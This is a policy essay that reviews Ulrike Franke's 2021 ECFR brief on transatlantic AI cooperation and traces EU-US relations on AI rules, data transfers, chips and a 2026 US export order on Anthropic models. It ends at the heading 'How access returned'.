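# Ulrike Franke's "Artificial divide": a 2021 paper on Europe, America and AI, and what followed

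## What the paper argues

Ulrike Franke's *Artificial divide* is a 16-page policy brief about whether Europe and the United States can work together on artificial intelligence. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think-tank, published it in January 2021. Franke was guarded about the prospects. She argued that both sides wanted to cooperate, but for different reasons, and that much could get in the way. She thought unglamorous military uses of AI, such as predicting when an aircraft part will need replacing, might be a good place to begin.

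Franke was then a policy fellow at ECFR, writing on drones, military technology and European defence. Her Oxford doctorate was on the use of drones by Western armed forces, according to *Dr Ulrike Franke*, a profile by the British defence institute RUSI. She wrote the paper as Donald Trump's first term was ending, and in her text Joe Biden is still president-elect. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, supported the work. In November 2020 it had also held an off-the-record online workshop with ECFR on transatlantic cooperation on military AI. That origin probably explains why the brief's most detailed recommendation concerns defence, even though most of its pages are about ethics, China and politics.

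Franke starts with a short history of European AI policy. Until about 2018, she writes, policymakers were unsure what to make of the rapid advances in machine learning. Between 2018 and 2020 they focused on national plans, and 21 EU member states published or drafted AI strategies. She writes that the next phase "could be" one of international, and specifically transatlantic, cooperation, and she saw signs of it in the new forums that governments had founded or proposed during 2020. The rest of the brief is about what might prevent that cooperation.

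### Two reasons to cooperate

Franke argues that Europe's reason is mainly ethical, a worry that people will build or use AI in ways that conflict with liberal democratic values. She identifies three places where problems can arise.

One problem is the AI system itself, which may have learned from biased or incomplete data, or may reach its conclusions in ways nobody can trace. Franke's examples include a risk-assessment tool in Florida's criminal justice system that labelled African-American defendants "high risk" at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Another problem is the setting, because even a perfectly reliable system may be the wrong choice for making decisions about someone's life. Her example is lethal autonomous weapons, which can use force without meaningful human control. The European Parliament had called in 2018 for negotiations on a treaty to prohibit them. A third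 problem is misuse, where the technology and general setting are acceptable but the goal is not. For example, a state can use AI surveillance to oppress a minority even if the system is not discriminatory by design.

These problems call for different remedies, though Franke does not say so. Better data and testing can help with a biased tool but not with a weapon that should not be choosing targets at all, and a technical standard will not stop a government that wants to persecute people. Two allies could therefore agree that AI should be "ethical" and still have most of the hard negotiating left to do.

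Franke argues that the EU had put itself at the front of AI ethics more publicly than any other actor. The European Commission's expert group had issued guidelines in April 2019 for trustworthy AI, meaning AI that is lawful, fair, transparent and under human oversight. Every national strategy touched on ethics, and Denmark and Lithuania made ethical rules their first priority. Americans were discussing ethics too, though less comprehensively. The US Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. But Franke noticed that the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up in 2018, brought up ethics mainly when writing about how to rally other countries around American leadership on AI cooperation.

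America's reasons for reaching out to Europe had more to do with China. Many in Washington feared that AI would give Beijing an economic or military edge, or control over the technical standards that everyone else would have to follow, and allies could help prevent that. Franke thinks this motive was so strong that even the Trump administration, which did not usually seek partners, did so.

Very few of the 21 strategies from European governments touched on the balance of power between states. The notable exception was France, which warned against becoming "digital colonies" of both "Chinese and American giants". Franke takes the word "American" as a sign that Europeans measured themselves on technology chiefly against the United States, "at least for now". A phrase from the one strategy she has just called exceptional is weak evidence for this. She has other support, above all that European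 efforts at regulation were still concentrating on American companies. But the opening summary's unqualified claim that Europe sees the US as its main competitor in AI goes further than her evidence supports.

Even if both sides want to cooperate, their motives matter because they lead to different policies. If the shared goal is ethical AI, Franke writes, Europe and America should work out common rules that each can enforce at home. If the goal is to slow China down, they need more targeted measures. American researchers had suggested that governments coordinate their screening of foreign investments and agree on common export controls on the chip supply chain so that China would keep depending on imported AI chips. A European government could accept the rules but reject the chip controls. So a summit communiqué in favour of "cooperation on AI" might cover two different plans, and the disagreement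 would surface only when officials had to draft specific policies.

### Obstacles, proposals and forums

Franke names four trends that "could pose problems":

- estrangement between the allies after the Trump years;
- Europe's pursuit of digital autonomy, including the hope of selling ethical AI as a European speciality;
- differing views on China;
- "potentially", Brexit, which would turn a conversation between two parties into one between three.

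She does not rank the items on her list, but she calls Europeans' becoming much more comfortable talking about autonomy the "most important aspect" of the estrangement. She considered this more important than the loss of trust, which she expected the two sides to repair eventually. On that reading, the first two items are largely one problem, and a friendlier president would not solve it.

Her proposals try to avoid these obstacles. Allies who cannot yet agree on ethics or on China can share knowledge and good practice, and fund research that helps both, such as privacy-preserving machine learning. They can also work together inside NATO on non-combat military AI, which she calls "low-hanging fruit". The idea is that uncontroversial projects create habits and platforms that harder cooperation can later build on. This is plausible, but she gives no example of it having worked for a comparable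 technology.

Franke ends the brief with the question of where all this should happen. NATO, the G7, the G20 and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance already brought Americans and at least some Europeans together. Franke added five newer bodies or proposals to this list, only two of which existed when she wrote.

| Forum | Purpose | Who started or proposed it | Status in January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
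| Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence | Responsible AI consistent with human rights and democratic values | Canada and France | Founded June 2020 |
| AI Partnership for Defense | Common approaches to adopting AI in defence | US Department of Defense | Founded September 2020 |
| D10 | Ten democracies creating alternative suppliers of 5G and other technologies, to avoid relying on China | UK prime minister Boris Johnson | Proposed |
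| Trade and Technology Council (TTC) | Joint EU-US standards on emerging technologies, including AI | European Commission | Proposed |
| Summit for Democracy | Strengthening democratic institutions, with a call to action for technology firms | Joe Biden | Proposed |

Franke recommended choosing the forum to suit the subject and involving the EU itself wherever possible, so that others could not water down European positions or play member states off against one another.

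The TTC does not fit her division of motives well. It was the European Commission's idea, and Franke herself writes that Brussels and Washington both feared Beijing would become the world's standard-setter. The D10 also came from a European government concerned about China. This does not contradict Franke, who claimed only that ethics was the "primary" reason for "many" European states, but the motives divided less neatly between Europe and the United States than a quick reading of her brief suggests.

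### What the argument rests on

Franke's qualitative paper draws on national strategies, American official documents, press reports, other think-tanks' studies and the November workshop, whose off-the-record discussions readers cannot check. She did not survey officials or measure how much cooperation already existed. She gave no probabilities for her four obstacles and no dates for future developments. She came closest to forecasting when she said that relations were "likely to improve" under Biden and that European and American views of China "may converge eventually". It is therefore fairer to judge the brief by whether problems arose in the areas she identified than to mark it as a set of predictions.

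The paper has two omissions that matter for such a test. First, it says nothing about the terms under which personal data may cross the Atlantic. It has no section on data, though it presents privacy as a matter of European pride in rule-making and briefly mentions data sharing as something the allies might do together. Second, it doesn't discuss a continent's reliance on a handful of general-purpose models. This omission comes from Franke's definition of AI. An explanatory box describes the AI of the day as "narrow", able to learn and do just one task. That description was standard in 2021 but is now outdated, because the language models that dominate the field handle many tasks. The definition also shaped her worries, which focus on systems that screen job applicants, assess defendants or schedule repairs.

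### The follow-ups of June and July 2021

Franke returned to the subject within months in *Artificial Intelligence diplomacy* (2021), a longer study with firmer advice. She finished it in June for the European Parliament's special committee on AI, which had asked for a study of what the technology meant for the EU's power abroad. Parts of it, including the passages on ethical AI as an obstacle, come straight from the January brief, as her footnotes acknowledge. The new material is mostly recommendations.

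In January Franke had observed that an American plan to use AI cooperation against China would find "only limited traction" in Europe. In June she repeated this and added that it therefore "may be advisable" to keep US-European cooperation on AI out of the confrontation with China altogether. She still wrote in the same study that the EU should work closely with the US, including to face China, and that Europe could not place itself at an equal distance from the two powers. Her point was that a joint project, on privacy research for example, would attract more European governments if nobody presented it as a move against Beijing. She also went further than she had in January by saying that none of the transatlantic differences should rule out cooperation.

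Franke argued in the June study, but not in the brief, that Europeans were borrowing their thinking about AI and power from Americans, and her own footnotes, full of American research, were evidence of it. The final report of the National Security Commission on AI mentioned China 699 times and Russia 64 times, but she wrote that Russia was at least equally important for European security. She proposed a European Security Commission on AI and a European research centre on the same questions. She also wanted the EU to encourage its members to publish military AI strategies, because only France had one at the time.

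She is less settled on how capable AI might become. Early in the study, she writes that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across intellectual tasks, "remains in the realm of science fiction". Twenty pages later, she warns against dismissing it as science fiction and cites a 2018 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years. She adds that even a rumour could be dangerous, because a state that believed its rival was close to developing it might strike first. The January brief only defined the term.

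Franke also carries over a tension that she does not resolve. She repeats her January warning that cooperation with the US becomes counterproductive if the EU treats ethical AI as a selling point. Two pages later, she recommends that the EU pursue that advantage, so that "AI made in Europe" becomes a sought-after product. Each passage is sensible on its own, but together they leave a European official unsure whether to share the rules with the Americans or use them to compete.

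*Geo-tech politics* (Franke and Torreblanca, 2021), a second ECFR brief published in July, widened the subject from AI to technology in general, including 5G networks and undersea cables. Franke wrote it with José Ignacio Torreblanca, who headed ECFR's Madrid office. Their slogan, which Franke had already used in June, was that "the technological is geopolitical". A government that regulates a foreign company or picks a telecoms supplier shifts power between states whether it means to or not, and they thought the EU mostly did not notice.

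In the brief, Franke and Torreblanca doubted that the "Brussels effect" would easily happen again. The term refers to the spread of EU rules abroad because firms that want the European market adopt them elsewhere too. European leaders tended to treat this as automatic. But the EU's 2018 data-protection law had spread while technology was "under the geopolitical radar", and by 2021 governments and companies everywhere understood what was at stake in such rules. Franke and Torreblanca thought the EU would have to win partners for its standards by offering access to its digital market and technical help to countries that adopted them.

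They wrote briefly but specifically about the United States, and filled the gap that Franke had left on data. A major agreement on data privacy, they wrote, would slow the drift towards separate sets of rules and help both sides "jointly take on China and other illiberal regimes". That is hard to reconcile with Franke's advice of the month before, which was to make the case for a transatlantic deal without bringing in China. She may not have changed her mind, since the July brief has a co-author and the proposed agreement concerns privacy, not AI cooperation as such. But the passage shows how difficult her advice was to follow, even for her. By then the allies had at least created a forum for talks, the TTC, which they announced at their summit in June. A shorter version of the brief, ECFR's *Europe needs a change in mindset on technology and geopolitics*, which first appeared in the journal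 Le Grand Continent on 26 July, leaves out the privacy agreement.

In its 2026 profile, ECFR describes Franke as a senior policy fellow in its Paris office. She is also a senior associate fellow at RUSI and a policy affiliate at GovAI, a research centre on the governance of AI. Her later work has mostly been about war and defence. The publications ECFR lists for her after 2021 cover drones in Ukraine, German security policy and the troubled Franco-German-Spanish fighter aircraft project. In 2026 she joined a podcast titled "Transatlantic turning point" from the Munich Security Conference. None of these titles is about relations between Europe and America over AI, and they don't indicate whether she would still make her 2021 argument in the same way.

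## Rules and data

Franke warns against treating ethical AI as a selling point because two European aims conflict. Europeans wanted people everywhere to build and use AI ethically, and a partner as powerful as the US could help with that. But many EU policymakers also expected ethical AI to give Europe a commercial advantage. They thought that as the public grew more worried about unethical AI and data security, customers would come to prefer AI "made in Europe", much as they hoped that strict privacy law would draw business to the continent. If Americans adopted the same standards, buyers would have one less reason to choose the European product. Franke claims only that Europe's commercial hopes "might" end up creating problems.

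Her evidence concerns European attitudes. She quotes Denmark's government, which did not want to copy the US or China because it thought both invested heavily in AI with little regard for ethics or privacy. She gives no example of a European official turning down an American offer in order to keep ethical AI European. She also says, in a single sentence on a separate problem, that many Europeans thought the US had no idea how to regulate cyberspace and little enthusiasm for trying.

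The Brussels effect, by contrast, benefits Europe most when everybody follows its rules. When American firms have to meet European standards, those standards no longer put European firms at a disadvantage, and officials in Brussels gain influence over products made elsewhere. So the tension Franke noticed is real, since the label loses value as the rules spread. But the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, weakens the label whatever Washington does. It covers any company that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever that company is based, so a Californian firm that complies can advertise the fact just as a French one can.

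Privacy law is not an encouraging precedent for the hope that regulation will bring commercial gains either. Brazil and others modelled laws on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2018 privacy law, but American platforms continued to dominate the European market. The European Commission still aims for leadership in AI. In *AI Act*, its introductory page on the law, it writes that the Act positions Europe "to play a leading role globally", which could mean setting standards or selling AI.

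### What became of the common rules

For about three years the two sides did roughly what Franke had recommended. Their new forum, the TTC, first met in Pittsburgh in September 2021, and in December 2022 its members published a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI. They planned to agree on terms, work together in international standards bodies and track AI risks, but did not propose a common law. In May 2023 they published a list of 65 shared terms, which they revised and extended in April 2024. A glossary is a modest achievement, but a company can hardly show the same test results to two regulators that define "bias" differently.

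The allies also tried something close to Franke's idea of mutually beneficial research. In January 2023 they agreed to work together on AI for weather forecasting, emergency response, health, electricity grids and farming. American officials said the partners would build joint models while each side kept its data at home.

The TTC's sixth ministerial meeting, in Leuven in April 2024, appears to have been its last. Nobody seems to have formally abolished the TTC, but the second Trump administration has dealt with the EU through trade talks instead. For example, the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026) records that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, joined European trade ministers by video on 30 November. Trade ministers can settle tariffs in such talks but are unlikely to work on definitions of bias.

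Two other forums on Franke's list also faded. In July 2024, the members of the Global Partnership on AI merged it with the AI work of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that already housed its secretariat. The partnership kept its name but is no longer a separate organisation. The Summit for Democracy met in 2021, 2023 and 2024. Its third meeting, in Seoul, had AI on the agenda and seems to have been the last, which is unsurprising because the project was so closely tied to Joe Biden.

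The Council of Europe, which Franke did not list, produced the closest thing to common rules, a convention on AI, human rights and democracy. The EU, the US and the UK all signed it on the same day in September 2024. To accommodate the Americans, the negotiators had let each party decide how to apply it to private companies. The convention binds only those that ratify it, however, and the US had not done so when Biden left office four months later. None of these efforts collapsed because of a European wish to keep ethical AI for Europe.

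### How the two systems drew apart

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, three months after Franke's paper. It sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, ranging from no duties to a ban. Before the law passed, the Council and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs, the kind of system that Franke's definition of AI had left out. The EU published the final text in July 2024.

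The US government was moving in a similar direction at the time. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report their safety tests to the government. The EU used the same kind of threshold for its strictest model rules but set it ten times lower. But a president can easily undo an executive order, and Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

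JD Vance, the new vice-president, explained the American objection at an AI summit in Paris three weeks later. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said the administration would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology firms. He complained about the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

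Most of the American pressure that followed was about digital rules other than the AI Act. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory. In November his commerce secretary linked relief from steel tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. American diplomats had also lobbied in April 2025 against the code of practice that the EU was preparing for makers of general-purpose AI models.

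Meanwhile, the EU was struggling to apply its own law. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the AI Act, but the standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. Europe's standards bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. The Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

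In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and in mid-2026 the Council and Parliament adopted the change in the Digital Omnibus on AI. One official reason was the missing standards. Philip Haynes, a public policy scholar writing in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, relates the changes to a debate about how Europe should balance innovation and competitiveness against protecting the public. The lawmakers also simplified the duties of smaller organisations. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls these changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time.

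It is hard to tell how much American pressure contributed, because European companies were also asking for a delay. Either way, the episode counts against the theory that strict rules are a selling point, since officials who were confident of that would not have presented a postponement as help for European competitiveness. Europe would also find it difficult to export a standard that is still unfinished.

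### The rules in December 2026

The law in force at the start of December 2026 looked like this:

| Subject | European Union | United States, federal level |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Bans on practices such as social scoring since February 2025; new bans since 2 December 2026, including on AI for making intimate deepfakes without consent | No general list; a 2025 law makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent |
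| General-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026 | Voluntary testing before release, and company pledges |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Rules start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products | No general AI law; older laws, for example on discrimination, still apply |

Most of Franke's examples of harm involved high-risk AI systems. The EU's main rules for those systems will start almost seven years after she wrote the paper.

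America has few rules on AI, but its approach has changed. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. Cameron (2026) described this as a sharp turn in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Compliance is voluntary, and officials gained no power to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times reported in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The administration finalised a testing framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

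On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Vance, whose position had changed little since Paris, used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

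Congress has not filled the gap. In June two House members, a Democrat and a Republican, circulated a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until members passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

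State governments have done more. In December 2025, Trump ordered a crackdown on their AI laws. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) identified California, which had passed more of these laws than any other state, as the hardest hit. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway. European officials looking for an American counterpart on AI law might find a better one in California's government than in the federal government.

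Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, argues that the EU and US are gradually converging on AI governance while their politics pull them apart. He traces the loss of trust to Trump's attempt to annex Greenland, not to any quarrel about technology. He also reports that policymakers admit in private to having more in common than they can say in public. That is plausible, but he heard it partly in off-the-record workshops, and his concrete examples are about social media, app stores and police access to electronic evidence.

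American and European rules on AI have arguably moved closer too. The American government now wants to test powerful models before release, and the EU requires their makers to evaluate them. California and New York passed laws in 2025 requiring large developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents. Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's code of practice, signed the White House accord. The EU has postponed the part of its law that both American and European companies found most burdensome.

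But the two governments are much more alike in what they worry about than in what they can make companies do. The Commission can demand information from a model's developer and impose a fine, while a company can decline the American government's test. European regulators also cannot accept American test results in place of their own while the American framework is secret. Scott is right that the two sides have moved closer since early 2025, when the administration seemed to object to almost any AI rule, but a company still cannot satisfy both governments with one set of paperwork.

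### Data transfers

Franke's brief remarks on data cover the GDPR, the "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to remove results about them, and joint research on privacy-preserving machine learning, which aims to train models without exposing the personal records behind them. She left out the legal basis for sending European personal data to the US. The EU's Court of Justice had thrown that basis into doubt only six months earlier by annulling an agreement called the Privacy Shield. *Le privacy shield est annulé par la Cour de justice !* (Wery, 2020) covers the annulment.

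Companies can send personal data freely from the EU to another country if the European Commission has decided that the country protects it adequately. The EU's Court of Justice takes this to mean protection essentially equivalent to Europe's own. It has annulled two of the Commission's decisions on the US, objecting both times to American surveillance law and to the lack of a remedy for Europeans in American courts. Biden responded with an executive order creating a Data Protection Review Court, and in July 2023 the Commission approved a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026.

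Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul this one too. He argued that the new review court was not independent and that American agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The judges rejected his case on 3 September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). He appealed to the Court of Justice, which has yet to rule.

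On 29 June 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, the US Supreme Court upheld Trump's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. This created a new problem for the framework, because the FTC enforces the promises that American companies make under it, and EU treaty law requires independent oversight of data protection. noyb, the campaign group of Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer whose cases brought down both earlier agreements, argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the whole structure has collapsed. It counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision. Europe's data protection authorities did not go that far, but they were worried enough to ask the Commission in July for a review.

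EU and US officials said at a conference in November that the framework is safe, according to Duball (2026) in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. Alex Greenstein of the US Department of Commerce said that the FTC could still police companies' commitments and that most complaints would be resolved before reaching it. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said that the ruling mainly affected the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data, and that companies could use other legal tools, such as standard contract clauses.

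Nobody disputes that the FTC can act, but Schrems doubts that it can do so against the president's wishes, and Greenstein's figure of 3,700 participants does not settle that. However, the count of 259 references does not show how many of them matter to the legal reasoning. Schrems had not filed his new challenge by mid-November, and Latombe began his case before the Supreme Court ruled, so European judges may not decide the question for some time. For now, European companies can still rely on the framework to send personal data to American AI providers that have joined it.

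The dispute over data also has little to do with a selling point. The Commission has tried three times to keep data flowing to the United States. Each attempt ran into trouble because European judges and campaigners objected to American law on surveillance or presidential power.

### Britain as a third party

As Franke had expected, Brexit added a third party to the conversation, but at first this did no harm. In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Being outside the EU may even have made it easier for Britain to bring them together. Britain and the US each founded an institute to test powerful models, and the two agreed in April 2024 to work together.

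The split showed in Paris in February 2025, when some 60 countries and the EU signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI and Britain joined the US in refusing. The British government gave its own reasons, saying the text was too vague on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. That September it signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with Washington, covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. The deal was not legally binding, and the Trump administration suspended it in December amid complaints about British trade policy, including a tax on digital services. Britain was then in much the same argument with the US as the EU was, despite its separate approach to AI.

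Britain has not really gone its own way on data. American companies can receive personal data from Britain under an extension to the EU-US framework, which is open only to companies that have joined the framework itself. If the Court of Justice annulled the EU's decision on the framework, the British arrangement might survive in law, but it would depend on a scheme that had lost its main purpose. There is little sign that Britain's presence as a separate negotiator is what stopped Europe and America from agreeing.

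### Why the rules clashed

American rejection of the rules did far more damage to transatlantic cooperation than European protection of a selling point. Franke's argument about "made in Europe" assumed that America would want to adopt Europe's standards and that Europe would be reluctant to share them. The US came closest to wanting them between 2021 and 2024, and in those years European officials worked with American officials to write shared definitions. Cooperation faded after the government changed in Washington, and by then the EU was delaying its own rules for fear that they would hurt its companies. Franke's single sentence about America's lack of enthusiasm for regulation proved more accurate than her longer argument about "made in Europe".

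## China and dependence on American technology

Franke doubted that many Europeans would join an American front against China, because they measured themselves mainly against American companies and felt less urgency about China. Many also wanted digital sovereignty, meaning that Europe would have its own technological capabilities and depend less on foreign companies and governments. Franke thought this might hinder cooperation with the US, though she stressed that it was not aimed at Americans.

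Franke had a little more evidence than the French strategy's warning about "digital colonies" and the few other strategies that discussed power. She wrote that Chinese purchases of European high-tech companies had caused concern, but she linked the push for sovereignty to worries about Americans buying European start-ups. She also noted that the French thought about technology in terms of power more often than any other Europeans. That should have made them natural recruits for an American campaign, but they were also among the most sceptical of the United States.

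The United States was not trying very hard to win Europe's cooperation either. The National Security Commission on AI had recommended formal agreements on AI cooperation with Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Vietnam, a list that included no European country. Franke traced America's declining interest in Europe to Barack Obama's presidency.

### Chips and China

Franke thought an anti-China partnership might include common export controls on the chip supply chain, and something similar came about. The US restricted chip sales to China from October 2022, and the Dutch government limited exports of machines made by ASML, a Dutch company that leads the world in chipmaking equipment. The EU adopted a policy of "de-risking", which means reducing its most dangerous dependencies on China without giving up trade. European views had moved some way towards America's, as Franke had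 thought they might.

The Dutch limits also suggest that Washington could get much of what it wanted without persuading Europe as a whole. ASML is the only company of its kind in the EU, so the Dutch government's position mattered far more than those of the other 26 member states, and a count of national strategies is a poor guide to a policy that depends on one company.

US policy then became less consistent. In *The Anthropic episode*, the legal scholar Théodore Christakis cites a former American official who complained in June 2026 that the US allowed exports of advanced AI chips to China. Franke had asked whether Europeans would join a front against China, but had not considered that the Americans might lose interest in parts of it.

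### Chip limits for allies

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration adopted the AI diffusion rule. It capped American AI chip imports for some EU states but not for others. The aim was to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. The Trump administration later dropped the rule.

The researchers Franke cited had wanted Europe and America to control exports to China together, but the diffusion rule made some Europeans subject to the controls too. It also divided the EU's single market, since a company could have bought chips freely in one member state but faced a cap in another. Franke had expected Europe to keep wanting autonomy after a change of president, and the rule, which came from a president most European governments liked, gave Europeans a reason to want it that had nothing to do with Trump.

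### A plan to escape American technology

Giorgos Verdi uses the diffusion rule to make the same point in *Get over your X: A European plan to escape American technology*, an ECFR policy brief from late 2025. Nearly five years earlier, Franke, also at ECFR, had been wary of encouraging the idea that digital sovereignty was directed against the US.

Verdi had more examples to draw on than Franke did. During talks over Ukraine's minerals, American officials had threatened to cut off the country's access to Starlink, the satellite internet service. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to American digital services after the US put sanctions on him. Microsoft has promised to go to court if the US government orders it to shut down its European cloud services, but Verdi points out that American companies must in the end obey American law. He also thinks Europe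 is unlikely to retaliate, because it depends on the US for its defence.

His answer is a "EuroStack", a set of European technologies in layers, where AI depends on cloud computing, which depends on chips. He wants Europe to build "just enough" of it to keep the most critical functions of the state running, rather than own all of it, and to start with the four layers where he thinks a cut-off would do the most harm.

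| Layer | Europe's position, according to Verdi | Some of his proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Space | A planned network of 290 satellites, not in service before 2031, against Starlink's 8,000 | Much more public money; reusable European rockets |
| Chips | Less than 10% of world manufacturing and 1% of design | More mainstream chips for cars and industry; an academy for chip designers |
| Cloud | European firms' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2025 | Only European providers in defence and public administration |
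| AI | Mistral, the main European developer, has 2% of the market for language models | Raise Europe's share of world computing power to 5% within five years and 10% within ten; back open-source models |

The AI targets will be hard to meet. Verdi expects the EU's planned "gigafactories" and France's data centres to provide only 2 per cent of the world's computing power by 2027. Because the world total keeps growing, Europe would have to build much faster than everyone else to reach 10 per cent.

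Verdi opens with an imagined crisis in November 2026, in which Trump gives himself the power to limit foreigners' access to American digital services, citing Europe's digital rules and taxes as a threat. A real cut-off happened five months before the imagined one, for a different reason.

### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the best human experts, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

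Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company disabled the models for all its customers because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models remained available.

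In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

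Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could produce the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order was protecting an ability that Chinese spies could already get from a Chinese model. Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document that caused the alarm misleading, for much the same reason.

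The legal method was also new. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" notice, which an essay in the Harvard Law Review describes as a confidential letter telling one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Under American rules, giving a foreigner inside the US access to controlled technology can count as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Another law firm, Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), found no precedent for citing military-intelligence risks to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

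### Europe's response

Most European users probably lost little, because Fable 5 was three days old and they could go back to an older Claude model or a competitor's. Companies whose software switched automatically to the newest model had more trouble. The loss was more serious for cyber defence, and *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) described allies' capabilities as "stunted by the loss". But some organisations that had tested an earlier preview of Mythos, including Cisco, kept access to it, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

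Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos after months of negotiation with the European Commission, including a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May. The EU first had to arrange suitable security, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, so ENISA still did not have the model when the American order came. ENISA officials were due to meet Anthropic on 18 June. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* reports that the discussion had by then turned to whether Anthropic could keep its promise without breaking the order.

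Politicians reacted more strongly than users did. Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who had challenged the EU-US data framework, was among those who called the order a "kill switch". The anger in France ranged from the nationalist Jordan Bardella to the left-winger Jean-Luc Mélenchon, who spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." In 2021 Franke had treated such language as a French exception, but by 2026 it was common enough for Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, to use it too. His Euronews opinion piece, *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026), described Europe as a digital colony "between two AI empires".

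The Commission reacted more calmly. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Euronews (2026) that such measures should not discriminate against partners, and the Commission saw the episode as further proof that Europe needed technological sovereignty. Newman (2026) reports in *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk.

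On 17 June the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told G7 leaders and technology executives in Evian that the US and the EU "need to be strong partners in AI". She said it was in both sides' interest for their citizens and companies to be able to use the best models safely (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*). At the same summit Britain asked for an exemption from the ban and did not get one, according to DW, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for broad access to American models. Boris Johnson had included both countries in his 2020 list for the D10, which was meant to reduce reliance on China, but six years later they were worried about access to American technology.

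### How access returned

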